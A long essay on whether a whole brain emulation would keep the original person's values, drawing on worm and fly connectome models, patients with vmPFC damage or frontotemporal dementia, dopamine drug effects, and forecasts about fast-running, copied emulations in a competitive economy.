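*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the possible routes for neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that help control feeding, sleep, arousal, reproduction and learning in many animals. The team counted two neurons as connected if the first makes a peptide, the second has a receptor for it, and both have fibres in the same bundle.

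By this definition, 34% of all possible peptide connections exist, compared with 2.5% of synaptic ones. In a nervous system of 302 neurons, that is about 31,000 peptide connections and 2,300 synaptic ones. Only 5% of the peptide connections link neurons that also share a synapse. One pair of neuron types has 18 different combinations of peptide and receptor. Peptides also strongly connect two neurons called CAN to the rest of the network, though these neurons seem almost irrelevant in a wiring diagram because they have no chemical synapses.

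These are possible routes inferred from genes and anatomy, so many of them may be little used. Chemicals also spread easily through a worm a millimetre long, and Randi and colleagues caution that diffusion may be slower, weaker or more local in a large brain. But the chemistry is no simpler in people. Humans have about as many genes for peptide receptors as the worm does, and most neurons in the mouse cortex make several peptides. Doctors treat insomnia with drugs that block the peptide orexin, so an emulation would probably have to include orexin to reproduce a person's desire to sleep.

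Better measurements can supply some of the information missing from the wiring diagram. Randi and colleagues' map of signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a newer model of the neurons that control crawling. Without stimulation, the model's neurons for moving forward settle at higher activity than those for reversing, and other researchers have found a similar forward bias in the worm. This bias is a very simple example of what a model of motivation needs to reproduce, because it affects what the animal does when nothing prompts it.

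### What fly models reproduce

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a model based mainly on wiring can reproduce much of what a brain does. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons of the adult brain using its connectome and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. They gave every neuron the same simple rules. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which leaks back toward a resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. They adjusted only one number to fit the fly, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value for all 50 million synapses.

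When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which some scientists thought attracted flies to low salt, would discourage feeding. Experiments on real flies confirmed this.

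Shiu and colleagues' model got 91% of its 164 testable predictions right, but many of those were easy. In one experiment, the team activated 106 types of neuron and checked whether each made the fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 did, so always predicting "no" would have been 87% accurate. The model was 95% accurate. Without that experiment, its overall accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model that leaves out so much biology.

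We can learn about motivation from the model's mistakes. It starts with every neuron silent, so it can't represent an action that the brain holds back by default and sometimes releases. It missed the role of one neuron that probably works this way, by inhibiting an inhibitor. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea. Blocking a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea only, had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neuron. This suggests that Usnea depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

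More important, Shiu and colleagues' model has no internal state. A real fly extends its proboscis for sugar when it is hungry, and hunger works largely by changing how sensitive its taste neurons are. The simulated fly's appetite is fixed, so it never gets full. The model reproduces a reflex and the circuit behind it, which is an achievement, but not the changing desire that normally controls the reflex.

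Other teams have given model flies a body. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk, groom, follow a scent and avoid obstacles. A 2024 version follows another fly using a visual system based on the wiring of real flies, but much simpler controllers produce most of its behaviour. Vaxenburg and colleagues' 2025 model walks, makes sharp turns in flight and steers through winding trenches. Its movements are very lifelike, but its controller is an artificial neural network trained partly to imitate real flies and contains no copy of a fly's brain. Someone watching a video of it could easily think otherwise, and people could make the same mistake about an emulated human who smiles at the right moments.

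Neither simulated body had a full set of fly motives. Zanichelli and colleagues report that real flies become more aggressive after isolation and prefer cooler places when hungry, and that females lose interest in males for a while after mating. Their descriptions of existing models include none of these behaviours.

### Are drives the hardest part to model?

tsvibt's worry about subcortical structures rests on two claims, that these regions are especially important for values and that they are harder to model than the cortex.

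Subcortical structures probably matter most for basic drives and much of temperament. In Steven Byrnes's theory, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem train the rest of the brain, which would make those circuits the source of most human concerns. This is still a theory, and patients whose character changed after damage to a particular brain region provide more direct evidence. But a promise to a dying friend, or a belief in free speech, must depend heavily on what the cortex has learned. An emulation with a perfectly copied hypothalamus but a crudely copied cortex would want food and company but wouldn't remember the particular people it wanted to be with.

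The claim that deep brain structures are difficult to model has some support, because they contain the greatest variety of neurons and variety makes modelling harder. The part of the fly's brain that processes vision consists of hundreds of near-identical columns. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 of its neurons with only 734 adjustable parameters, because neurons of the same type could share settings. A region with many types of neuron and few copies of each would need far more parameters for the same number of cells, and would offer fewer examples from which to estimate each one.

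On the other hand, the genome specifies many of these deep circuits, so they should vary less from person to person than the learned connections in the cortex. Scientists could study them in many donated brains, and in animals, before scanning the person to be emulated. According to Byrnes, they also make up less than a tenth of the brain. Shiu and colleagues' model did well on feeding and grooming, which are inborn behaviours that resemble human drives much more than human memories.

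As tsvibt argues, a hurried team would probably model these regions badly, but the regions may not be the hardest to model in the long run. Preserving a person's values may be harder because a standard model of the hypothalamus would leave out small individual differences.

### Filling gaps by trial and error

Every emulation will contain numbers that nobody could measure, and tsvibt also worries that engineers will fill these gaps with whatever works. Many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signal passes through two synapses and its final strength is the product of theirs. In the original brain the strengths are 3 and 4, giving 12. Engineers who can observe only the result might settle on 2 and 6, which also gives 12, so the copy will pass every test in calm conditions. But if fear adds 2 to the first synapse, the original's signal rises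 to 5 × 4 = 20 and the copy's to 4 × 6 = 24, so the copy overreacts to fear.

Researchers already fill gaps in biological data by fitting models to recorded brain activity. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 worm neurons with a simulated body, crawls toward food in a realistic zigzag. Its developers had a computer search for synaptic properties that reproduced the recordings, without strictly holding each synapse to what biologists know about its neurotransmitter. That is reasonable for studying how worms crawl, but it doesn't establish that the synapses resemble those of any real worm.

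Tuning a model can also reproduce how real neurons behave. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted their model of the fly visual system until it could detect motion in film clips, and many of its neurons then behaved like the corresponding ones in real flies. This depended on correct wiring, since the results were worse when they altered the connections or the signs of the synapses. Cowley and colleagues instead trained a model on the behaviour of courting flies, including flies in which they had silenced particular neurons. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the activity they later measured in real neurons.

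The fly's visual system evolved to detect motion, so tuning a model of it to detect motion brings the model closer to how the fly's brain does it. No similar task would bring a model closer to one person's character, such as his particular mix of loyalty and impatience. A company would more likely tune an emulation for what it can measure and sell, such as fluent conversation or good work.

This is selection on a correlated trait, the same process that could change temperament in enhanced children, but it could be much stronger. Parents might choose among ten embryos, while engineers might try 1,000 settings of the unknown numbers and keep the best performer, which would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the typical candidate. If performance had a correlation of −0.2 with concern for others, the winner would be about 0.65 standard deviations less concerned than the average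 candidate. The correlation is invented and could as easily be positive, but the danger is that nobody would be checking whether concern for others had changed.

Engineers could make an emulation more likely to keep the person's personality and motivation by tuning it to match the person instead of to perform a job. Before the scan, they could record how the person's brain and body respond to good news, insults, boredom and other people's pain, then reject any settings that didn't reproduce those responses. They should keep some recordings out of the tuning to test the result. No feasible set of recordings would determine every setting, but this method would favour emulations that feel and react like the original, which tuning for performance alone would not.

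### What would count as success for personality?

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that is human in general from one that reproduces a particular person. For the second, they require activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, along with most of the person's memories and skills. That standard is too weak to ensure that values are kept. An emulation that remembered a man's whole life but no longer loved anyone in it might still resemble him more than anyone else, because nobody else has his memories.

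The most demanding test would be a personalised Turing test, which the emulation would pass if people who know the original couldn't tell whether an answer came from that person or the emulation. But conversation mainly tests memory and style, which a model built from the person's diary can partly imitate.

Memories and skills are easier to check than motivation because there are correct answers, such as the name of a first teacher or the notes of a sonata. Motivation shows in what someone chooses to do without instructions, how much effort or money they will spend on it, and when they stop. For example, an emulation of a devoted gardener should ask about the garden before anyone mentions it.

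A fair comparison also has to remove what everybody shares. Most people rate kindness well above power, so an emulation with no trace of the original's character could still agree with most of that person's answers. Let $o_i$ be the original's response to question or situation $i$, $e_i$ the emulation's response, and $\mu_i$ the average person's. A better measure of success is

$$r=\mathrm{cor}\,(e_i-\mu_i,\ o_i-\mu_i)$$

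calculated over many situations. An emulation that has kept only general human nature will score about zero, however sensible its answers seem. The highest score one can reasonably expect is below 1, because people don't answer identically twice. If the original's own responses a month apart have a correlation of 0.8 by this measure, an emulation that reaches 0.8 has done as well as the person would.

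The situations should include hunger, tiredness, fear and provocation, since a model with fixed neuromodulators could match the original perfectly in a good mood but be unable to enter any other mood. The test also has to last long enough to reveal the effects of slow changes in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation could ignore the growth of new neurons if it only had to be faithful for a few days. Other slow changes, such as the growth and loss of branches on neurons, take months. An emulation without them might pass every test in its first week but later fail to get over a bereavement or grow fond of a new colleague.

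Researchers could try a small version of this test on flies long before anyone scans a person. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and each fly's preference lasts for days. A team could record one fly's preference, map its brain, and check whether a model built from the map turns the same way. A model that walked perfectly but had the wrong preference, or none, would reproduce behavior that flies share but not this fly's own habit.

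## What happens to a person's values when the brain is altered?

A brain injury can make people care much less about others without making them noticeably less intelligent. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he kept his speech, memory and intelligence but no longer seemed to care about other people's feelings or his commitments to them. A modern patient known as EVR, a happily married father and a leader in his community, changed similarly after surgeons removed a tumour.

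Medical cases like these are the closest available evidence on what copying errors might do to an emulated person. Gage's story depends on a few old reports, so studies of groups of patients are a better guide.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Both men had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area behind the forehead that helps to produce emotions such as guilt and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides in adulthood by a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A psychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses used interviews and relatives' reports to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Five of the six, including the person with an IQ of 143, had severe impairments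 in all three.

The patients judged 50 short scenarios, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. In the hardest dilemmas, a person could typically save several lives by doing something horrible, such as smothering their own baby. The odds that a vmPFC patient would approve were about five times those in either comparison group. But the patients rejected the proposed act in every easier dilemma, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on moral rules they still knew, without the emotional reaction that normally comes with harming someone.

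Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the dilemmas didn't really set duty against the greater good. Five philosophers put only 48% of the emotionally charged ones in that category. Koenigs and colleagues repeated their analysis using the philosophers' classification and got a similar result. The vmPFC patients chose the greater good 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for the other participants. Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, list three more studies with similar findings, each of seven to nine vmPFC patients.

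The change in these patients is a plausible case of value drift, because no argument persuaded them to change their minds and few people would agree in advance to lose their capacity for guilt. Some philosophers would still consider the patients' answers an improvement.

Hypothetical dilemmas are a weak test of how people behave. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) gave 25 patients with vmPFC damage a chance to earn money by squeezing a handle, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. The patients earned about as much for themselves as the comparison groups did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. The groups were similar in cognitive ability and general apathy, so neither explains the difference.

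People with damage near the midline of the brain made less effort for the stranger, while those with damage slightly to the side made relatively more. Two faults in neighbouring areas of an emulation could therefore change a person's character in opposite directions.

Some tests miss the problem. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, 28 patients had difficulty learning to earn rewards for other people, yet rated their own empathy about as highly as healthy people did. Scheffer and colleagues expected 13 vmPFC patients to avoid empathy when they had the choice, but when the patients saw photographs of refugee children, they chose to focus on the child's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 37% for healthy people and 44% for people with other injuries. The patients may have wanted to empathise but done it badly, or the task may have been too unlike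 daily life. With so few patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

Age at injury matters too. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral* (2014) describes people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) was damaged at 16 or younger. They were more willing than other groups to approve of selfish acts, such as lying on a CV or harming an annoying boss, and those injured before the age of five were the most willing. People injured as adults rarely approved, probably because they had already learned the rules. The study had only eight patients with early injuries, but it suggests a difference between uploading and enhancement. An emulated adult with a faulty vmPFC could still rely on moral lessons learned earlier, while an enhanced child whose vmPFC developed badly might never learn them. There is no evidence,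 however, that selecting for intelligence would cause such damage.

### Losing empathy to dementia

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and loss of empathy is one of its early symptoms. *Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Carr and Mendez, 2018) combined ten studies and found that patients scored about 1 standard deviation (SD) below healthy people on emotional empathy. On a questionnaire about concern for others, the gap was 1.12 SDs. If scores follow a normal curve, the average patient scored lower than about 87% of healthy people.

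*Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* tested whether the loss of concern is simply part of the general decline in thinking that the disease eventually causes. In 37 patients at an early or mild stage, problems with planning, self-control and recognising emotions did not explain the loss of concern, though they seemed to explain some other difficulties, such as trouble understanding other people's intentions.

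The loss also seems to affect behaviour. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* linked a weaker reluctance to harm others to both antisocial behaviour and shrinkage in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC.

Patients often don't realise that they have changed. Researchers therefore ask a relative or friend to describe the patient's empathy, according to *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*. An emulation with a similar fault might sincerely insist that it loved its family as much as ever.

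### Compulsions caused by dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that supply dopamine to the circuits for movement. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. These drugs also reach the circuits for reward. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) lists compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour among the possible results.

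Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 patients in Luxembourg and found impulse control disorders in 15.4% of those taking agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them. The study did not assign the drugs at random, but age at diagnosis, sex and other medicines made little or no difference to the risk.

Estimates from other studies cited in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* range from 3.5% to 58.3%, partly because researchers count different behaviours. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients reported at least one compulsive behaviour; 23.2% reported binge eating, but only 4.2% reported compulsive gambling.

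In the same survey, most of these behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't give a recovery rate. But some people probably stopped because of the compulsions, so if nobody recovered, we would expect the behaviours to be more common among those who had stopped. If the behaviour does fade, the person's earlier priorities must have survived in the brain while the drug kept them from guiding behaviour, so a man who gambled away his family's savings may have loved his family throughout.

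The drugs affect some people much more than others. Younger patients and those with a family history of gambling problems are at higher risk. A slightly wrong dopamine setting in emulation software could likewise be harmless for most people and disastrous for a few. Suppose that it changed 8.5% of people, the difference between the two groups in Luxembourg. The chance that the first ten emulations would all escape is

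$$(1-0.085)^{10} \approx 0.41$$

so engineers could easily conclude that the setting was safe.

### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Surgeons can also treat Parkinson's with deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to alter activity in structures far below the cortex. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some patients have become hypersexual and others more apathetic. Researchers disagree about how often personality changes after stimulation and whether the stimulation is the cause.

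Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether the evidence justified the amount of ethical concern. The evidence is thin. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) point to a lack of randomised trials. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses that Parkinson's itself can also change a patient's mood and personality. The electrodes may therefore not be the cause of a change after surgery.

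Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, reply that the trials Gilbert's team wants might not settle the matter either, partly because averages can hide changes in individuals. If stimulation made ten patients reckless and ten others timid, the average would stay the same though all twenty had changed.

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 49 patients who named the characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners then rated those characteristics over time. On average, the ratings rose after surgery. This is reassuring about the typical patient, but it doesn't rule out serious losses in a few.

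Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder aims to change how a patient feels and behaves, so it is a more direct test. In interviews for *Becoming more oneself?*, many patients said they had become more assertive or had regained interest in things. They generally returned to their old interests instead of finding new ones, although one began to enjoy different music. Stimulation seems to have changed how strongly these people felt and expressed what they cared about more than what they cared about.

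### What relatives notice

*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, about how a disease had changed someone close to them. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. All three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree. But when asked whether the patient was still "the same person underneath", on a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave an average rating of 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

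Changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion best predicted how different the person seemed. In a statistical model covering all three diseases, a 1 SD change in those traits went with a 0.73 SD change in how different the person seemed. Loss of language had a much smaller effect (0.15), and memory loss had essentially none (−0.03). *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced* also found no correlation between memory symptoms and whether spouses felt their relationship had continued.

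Strohminger and Nichols recruited relatives through online support groups and asked them about moral traits and identity in the same survey, so an angry or exhausted spouse might have answered both harshly. Memory may also matter more than the overall result suggests. Its effect among the Alzheimer's patients alone was 0.28, which was not statistically significant but could be real. A contributor to the *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* warns that we may think someone is still the same person even after a large change if we think the change makes them better.

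The survey at least shows what the people closest to someone would miss. It also gives another reason to doubt Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an individual emulation, which relies heavily on memories and skills.

### Injuries that leave character alone

Many brain injuries don't appear to affect concern for others. Lockwood and colleagues' comparison group included 15 patients with damage outside the vmPFC, mostly from bleeding around the brain, who earned about as much for the stranger as healthy people did. Koenigs and colleagues' 12 patients with other injuries also judged the dilemmas normally. However, the researchers had excluded people with damage to certain regions important for emotion, so these results show only that damage in some places leaves concern for others mostly intact.

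Severe memory loss doesn't seem to make people callous either. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of events. Lloyd and colleagues list a study in which 12 patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain judged moral dilemmas much as healthy people did. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that five such patients were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save others, and showed stronger physical signs of emotion while deciding.

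Surgeons repairing the main artery from the heart sometimes cool a patient to 20°C or below and stop the circulation. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the longest safe interruption. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* describes a 2018 study in which patients, most of them deeply cooled, had a long-term quality of life similar to that of people who had coronary surgery without such an interruption. Quality of life doesn't measure character, since a man who had stopped loving his wife could still rate his health as good. But families would probably notice if the operation often changed people profoundly. General anaesthesia is a milder and far more common interruption, and people ordinarily wake from it with the same loyalties and convictions.

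Like recoveries from deep coma, these cases suggest that character can survive an interruption in brain activity. They don't show that an emulation could tolerate errors in its copy of the brain's wiring or chemistry.

### How copying errors would differ from injuries

A stroke or tumour usually damages one area, whereas a scanner would make small errors throughout the brain. Whether those errors mattered would depend partly on whether they were independent. Suppose that a neuron adds up signals from $N$ equally strong synapses, and that each synapse in the copy has a random error of typical size $s$. The errors partly cancel out, so the typical error in the total is only

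$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 10,000 synapses and random errors of 50%, the total would be off by about 0.5%. But if the software made every synapse 5% too strong, the errors wouldn't cancel out and the total would be off by 5%. Real circuits are more complicated, because feedback can amplify or correct a small error. Still, a small mistake repeated throughout the brain could do more harm than much larger random ones.

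Dopamine agonists are therefore probably a better guide than strokes to this kind of error, because they change the same chemical signal in many places at once. Lesions would be more relevant if engineers modelled one region much worse than the rest, as tsvibt fears will happen with the structures that shape drives and emotion. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because a badly modelled region could send wrong signals rather than going silent like dead tissue. Patients' brains also have months or years to adapt before researchers test them.

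Head injuries and Alzheimer's disease cause more widespread damage, but the evidence from them is mixed. In studies that Lloyd and colleagues list, 29 adults with head injuries were unusually willing to accept harm for the greater good, while 25 teenagers with head injuries were as morally mature as their uninjured peers. *Meta-Analysis of Personality Traits in Alzheimer's Disease* describes several competing theories of how the disease changes personality. One is that patients change in a similar direction but keep their ranking relative to each other on each trait. A shared error in emulation software could similarly make every uploaded person a little colder while preserving the differences between them.

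### Faults that would show and faults that could pass

| Fault in the emulation | Nearest medical case | Would tests of memory and skill reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't form new memories | Damage to the hippocampus | Yes, within minutes |
| It can't find words or follow speech | Loss of language after a stroke | Yes, at once |
| It moves clumsily or slowly | Parkinson's disease or ALS | Yes, at once |
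| It feels little guilt or concern | vmPFC damage or early frontotemporal dementia | Often not |
| Rewards tempt it too strongly | Dopamine agonists | Probably not |
| It works less hard for others than for itself | vmPFC damage | No, if it does the tests for its own benefit |

Three of Koenigs and colleagues' six patients scored in the normal range on all the reported tests of intelligence, memory, language comprehension and mental control, but two of those three had severely impaired empathy and guilt. An emulated accountant with the same impairment could remember every client, prepare a difficult tax return and explain why embezzlement is wrong. If the software also made rewards too tempting, the accountant might behave well for months and then start gambling with a client's savings.

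## What would living as an emulation do to a person's values?

Suppose technicians copy Maria, a 45-year-old doctor, without harming her or making any errors. Her emulation wakes with all her memories, affections and principles. But it has no stomach, it may think a hundred times faster than Maria's friends, and whoever owns the computer can copy it, alter it or switch it off. Its values would start identical to hers but could then change under pressures no biological person has faced. The closest evidence comes from patients, prisoners and ageing adults, and much of the rest is economic forecasting.

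### What a simulated body would have to supply

Many motives depend on signals from the body. A few people are born unable to make leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, and are ravenous from infancy until doctors supply it. Men whose treatment for prostate cancer suppresses testosterone usually lose much of their sexual desire. Neither group has a damaged brain. An emulation that received no hormones at all would be in a far more abnormal state than people in either group.

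An emulated brain would need more than sights and sounds. It would need the hormones of hunger, stress, sex and sleep, at levels that rise and fall over hours and days, as well as touch, warmth, and signals from the heart, lungs and gut. The simulated body would also have to react to the brain. Fear makes the heart pound, for example, and feeling it pound adds to the fear. If engineers only played the emulation a recording of a calm body, it might never become properly frightened.

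Some bodily signals matter less than others. People paralysed from the neck down lose most feeling below the injury but still love their families and hold to their principles. Their blood still carries hormones to the brain, so motivation probably depends more on hormones than on touch or movement.

Designers would be tempted to leave out the unpleasant parts of human life. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, uses standard economics to forecast a world run by emulations, and points out that they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. But tiredness sends people home from work. An emulation of Maria that never tired could work through every evening she would have spent with her children, without ever deciding that work mattered more.

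### Alone, or among people who barely move

The first emulation might have nobody like itself to talk to. Prisoners in solitary confinement typically spend 23 hours a day in a cell, with very little human contact. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which isolated prisoners had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than others (by 0.41 standard deviations), more psychotic symptoms (0.35) and more hostility (0.38). In a study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, the odds of self-harm were about ten times higher for those who had been in disciplinary confinement.

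Isolation doesn't explain all of that gap. Prisoners with a mental disorder are more likely to be put in solitary in the first place, and punishment in a bare cell is harsher than lack of company alone. The studies also measured symptoms rather than values, though hostility is close to a value. The effects look milder on long missions. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, and all six finished. But they had company, had passed a selection process, and knew when they would get out.

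Running at high speed could isolate an emulation even on a busy network. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* starts from a room in a Japanese cartoon where a year passes for every day outside, and calls it a "super-supermax prison". Its occupants can't leave, send a message or order a spare part. An emulation running at that speed could do all three, but they would seem slow to it. A web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes.

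According to the essay, an emulation can switch to another task while it waits, or slow down to ordinary speed. Other emulations running at the same speed could also keep it company. These measures would probably protect its sanity, but they wouldn't preserve the relationships it started with. At 100 times human speed, Maria's emulation would live through a century between her daughter's tenth and eleventh birthdays.

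### A century of experience in a year

People change a good deal over a lifetime without anyone editing them. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed up Scottish people whose teachers had rated six aspects of their character, such as perseverance and conscientiousness, in about 1950. At about 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Simple correlations showed no significant stability over the 63 years. A more complex analysis that allowed for differences between raters found some stability in how steady people's moods were.

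The study probably overstates how much an emulated adult would change, because a teacher and a pensioner may mean different things by "perseverance" and because 14-year-olds are still growing up. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* cites meta-analyses in which people's traits became more stable between adolescence and adulthood.

Studies of adults allow a rough estimate. Let $r(T)$ be the correlation between people's scores on a trait and their scores $T$ years later. If each year removes the same proportion of the correlation, then after a century

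$$r(100)=r(T)^{100/T}$$

The table applies this to two older studies that Harris and colleagues describe. The ranges cover the different traits each study measured.

| People studied | Interval | Measured correlation | Implied after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard graduates, from about 22 to 67 | 45 years | 0.19 to 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Men, from middle age to about 77 | 30 years | 0.28 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.37 |

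The last column is probably too low, because the formula treats errors in the questionnaires as real change and compounds them. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, for example, reports average trait correlations of 0.68 over the first three years and 0.69 over the next three. Multiplying the two predicts 0.47 for all six years, but the measured figure was 0.56.

Even so, most of the estimates for a century fall in or near the range of 0.05 to 0.2 that Kandler and colleagues found for correlations between German parents' and children's values. The comparison is loose because the estimates are for personality traits, not values. But it suggests that after one calendar year at 100 times human speed, Maria's emulation might resemble the Maria who entered the scanner about as much as a child resembles a parent. Emulation could therefore produce as much change within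 a single mind as critics of the genetic route worry about between generations.

Correlations also miss changes that everybody shares. The medical students became more agreeable by 0.72 SD over six years, a period that an emulation running at 100 times human speed would live through in 22 days. Some of that change was probably ordinary maturing, and becoming more agreeable is welcome. But if a job or a way of life changes people's character, thousands of emulations doing the same job could all change in the same way.

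There is no human evidence on how values change beyond a normal lifespan. The longest documented human life is 122 years, and Maria's emulation would pass that age in about nine months. Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries minds will become too inflexible to compete, as other complex systems do after long adaptation to one environment. If he is right, rigidity would be a greater danger than drift in extreme old age. An emulation might hold firmly to its values but fail to apply them to new situations.

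An emulation doesn't have to run faster than a human brain. At human speed, it would change no faster than a person does, and perhaps more slowly in later life if the software left out brain ageing.

### Drifting away from the original

If the scan leaves the original person alive, the person and the emulation can compare experiences. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay, uses this pair as a model of how a more capable mind could stay loyal to a less capable one. Its writer is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, protect them, and not want its own improved successors to harm them. Torture, or running at 10,000 times human speed until it went mad, could end that loyalty, but the writer thinks any competent plan would avoid both.

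Full agreement is harder to keep than affection. The emulation's life diverges from the original's from the first moment, and the writer expects it to drift unless it keeps studying the original to stay familiar with her goals. Running at high speed makes that difficult. If Maria talked to her emulation for an hour every week, and it ran at 100 times her speed between calls, it would wait nearly two years for each call. The writer suspects that in most cases close agreement would eventually break down, leaving only general goodwill.

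In the discussion below the essay, a commenter says that a faster copy would soon diverge, because even ten years of normal life had changed the commenter's own values. The writer replies that people usually endorse how their values have changed. The commenter doubts this and guesses that about 70% of the apparent endorsement is a tautology, since we judge our present values by those same values. The commenter attributes another 20% to self-justification and only 10% to what our earlier selves would have approved. The percentages are invented, but the objection is good, because whether a change counts as value drift depends on what the earlier person would think of it, and normally nobody can ask them.

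An emulation's values could be compared with those of a saved copy of its earlier self. Hanson calculates that emulations could afford to save a copy every five subjective minutes. After a century, an emulation could wake the copy from its first day and ask what it thought of how its values had changed. The copy would need time to understand the reasons for each change, and it would change too as it learned them. It would still provide a better check than memory, and biological people have no such copy to consult.

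### Copies in a competitive market

An employer who needs a thousand good doctors could train one emulation and copy it. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson predicted that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. In his later book, he expects employers to copy useful emulations until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. Most of the wages would then go to copies of about a thousand people. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he imagines billions or even trillions of copies of each person.

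This could transform the values of a population while every individual kept theirs. Suppose that lineage A and lineage B start out with equal numbers, and A multiplies faster because it cares less about evenings off. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the number of times each lineage doubles per year, then after $t$ years

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B}=2^{(g_A-g_B)\,t}$$

Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. If B doubles every three weeks and A grows 5% faster, A outnumbers B by about 3 to 1 after two years. If A grows 20% faster, the ratio is about 120 to 1. These growth rates are only illustrative, but the ratio depends heavily on the size of A's advantage. If wages barely cover the cost of running, B may be unable to pay for its hardware and disappear.

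Much depends on which values help people compete. Based on studies of productive workers today, Hanson expects most emulations to be conscientious, agreeable, calm, religious and married. He also expects them to work perhaps 12 hours a day. He thinks brains are too complicated to redesign, so designers are unlikely to remove any major human capacity, but interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken. A bleaker objection, published by Econlib (2016), is that employers who can choose anyone will choose the most "robot-like" people, workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Even in Hanson's more cheerful forecast, the range of human values would narrow.

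Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that do one task, often for about an hour, and then end. He thinks they would see ending as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. This would be a big change in how people feel about survival, and it would come partly from employers hiring only people who already felt that way.

### Copies that act as one

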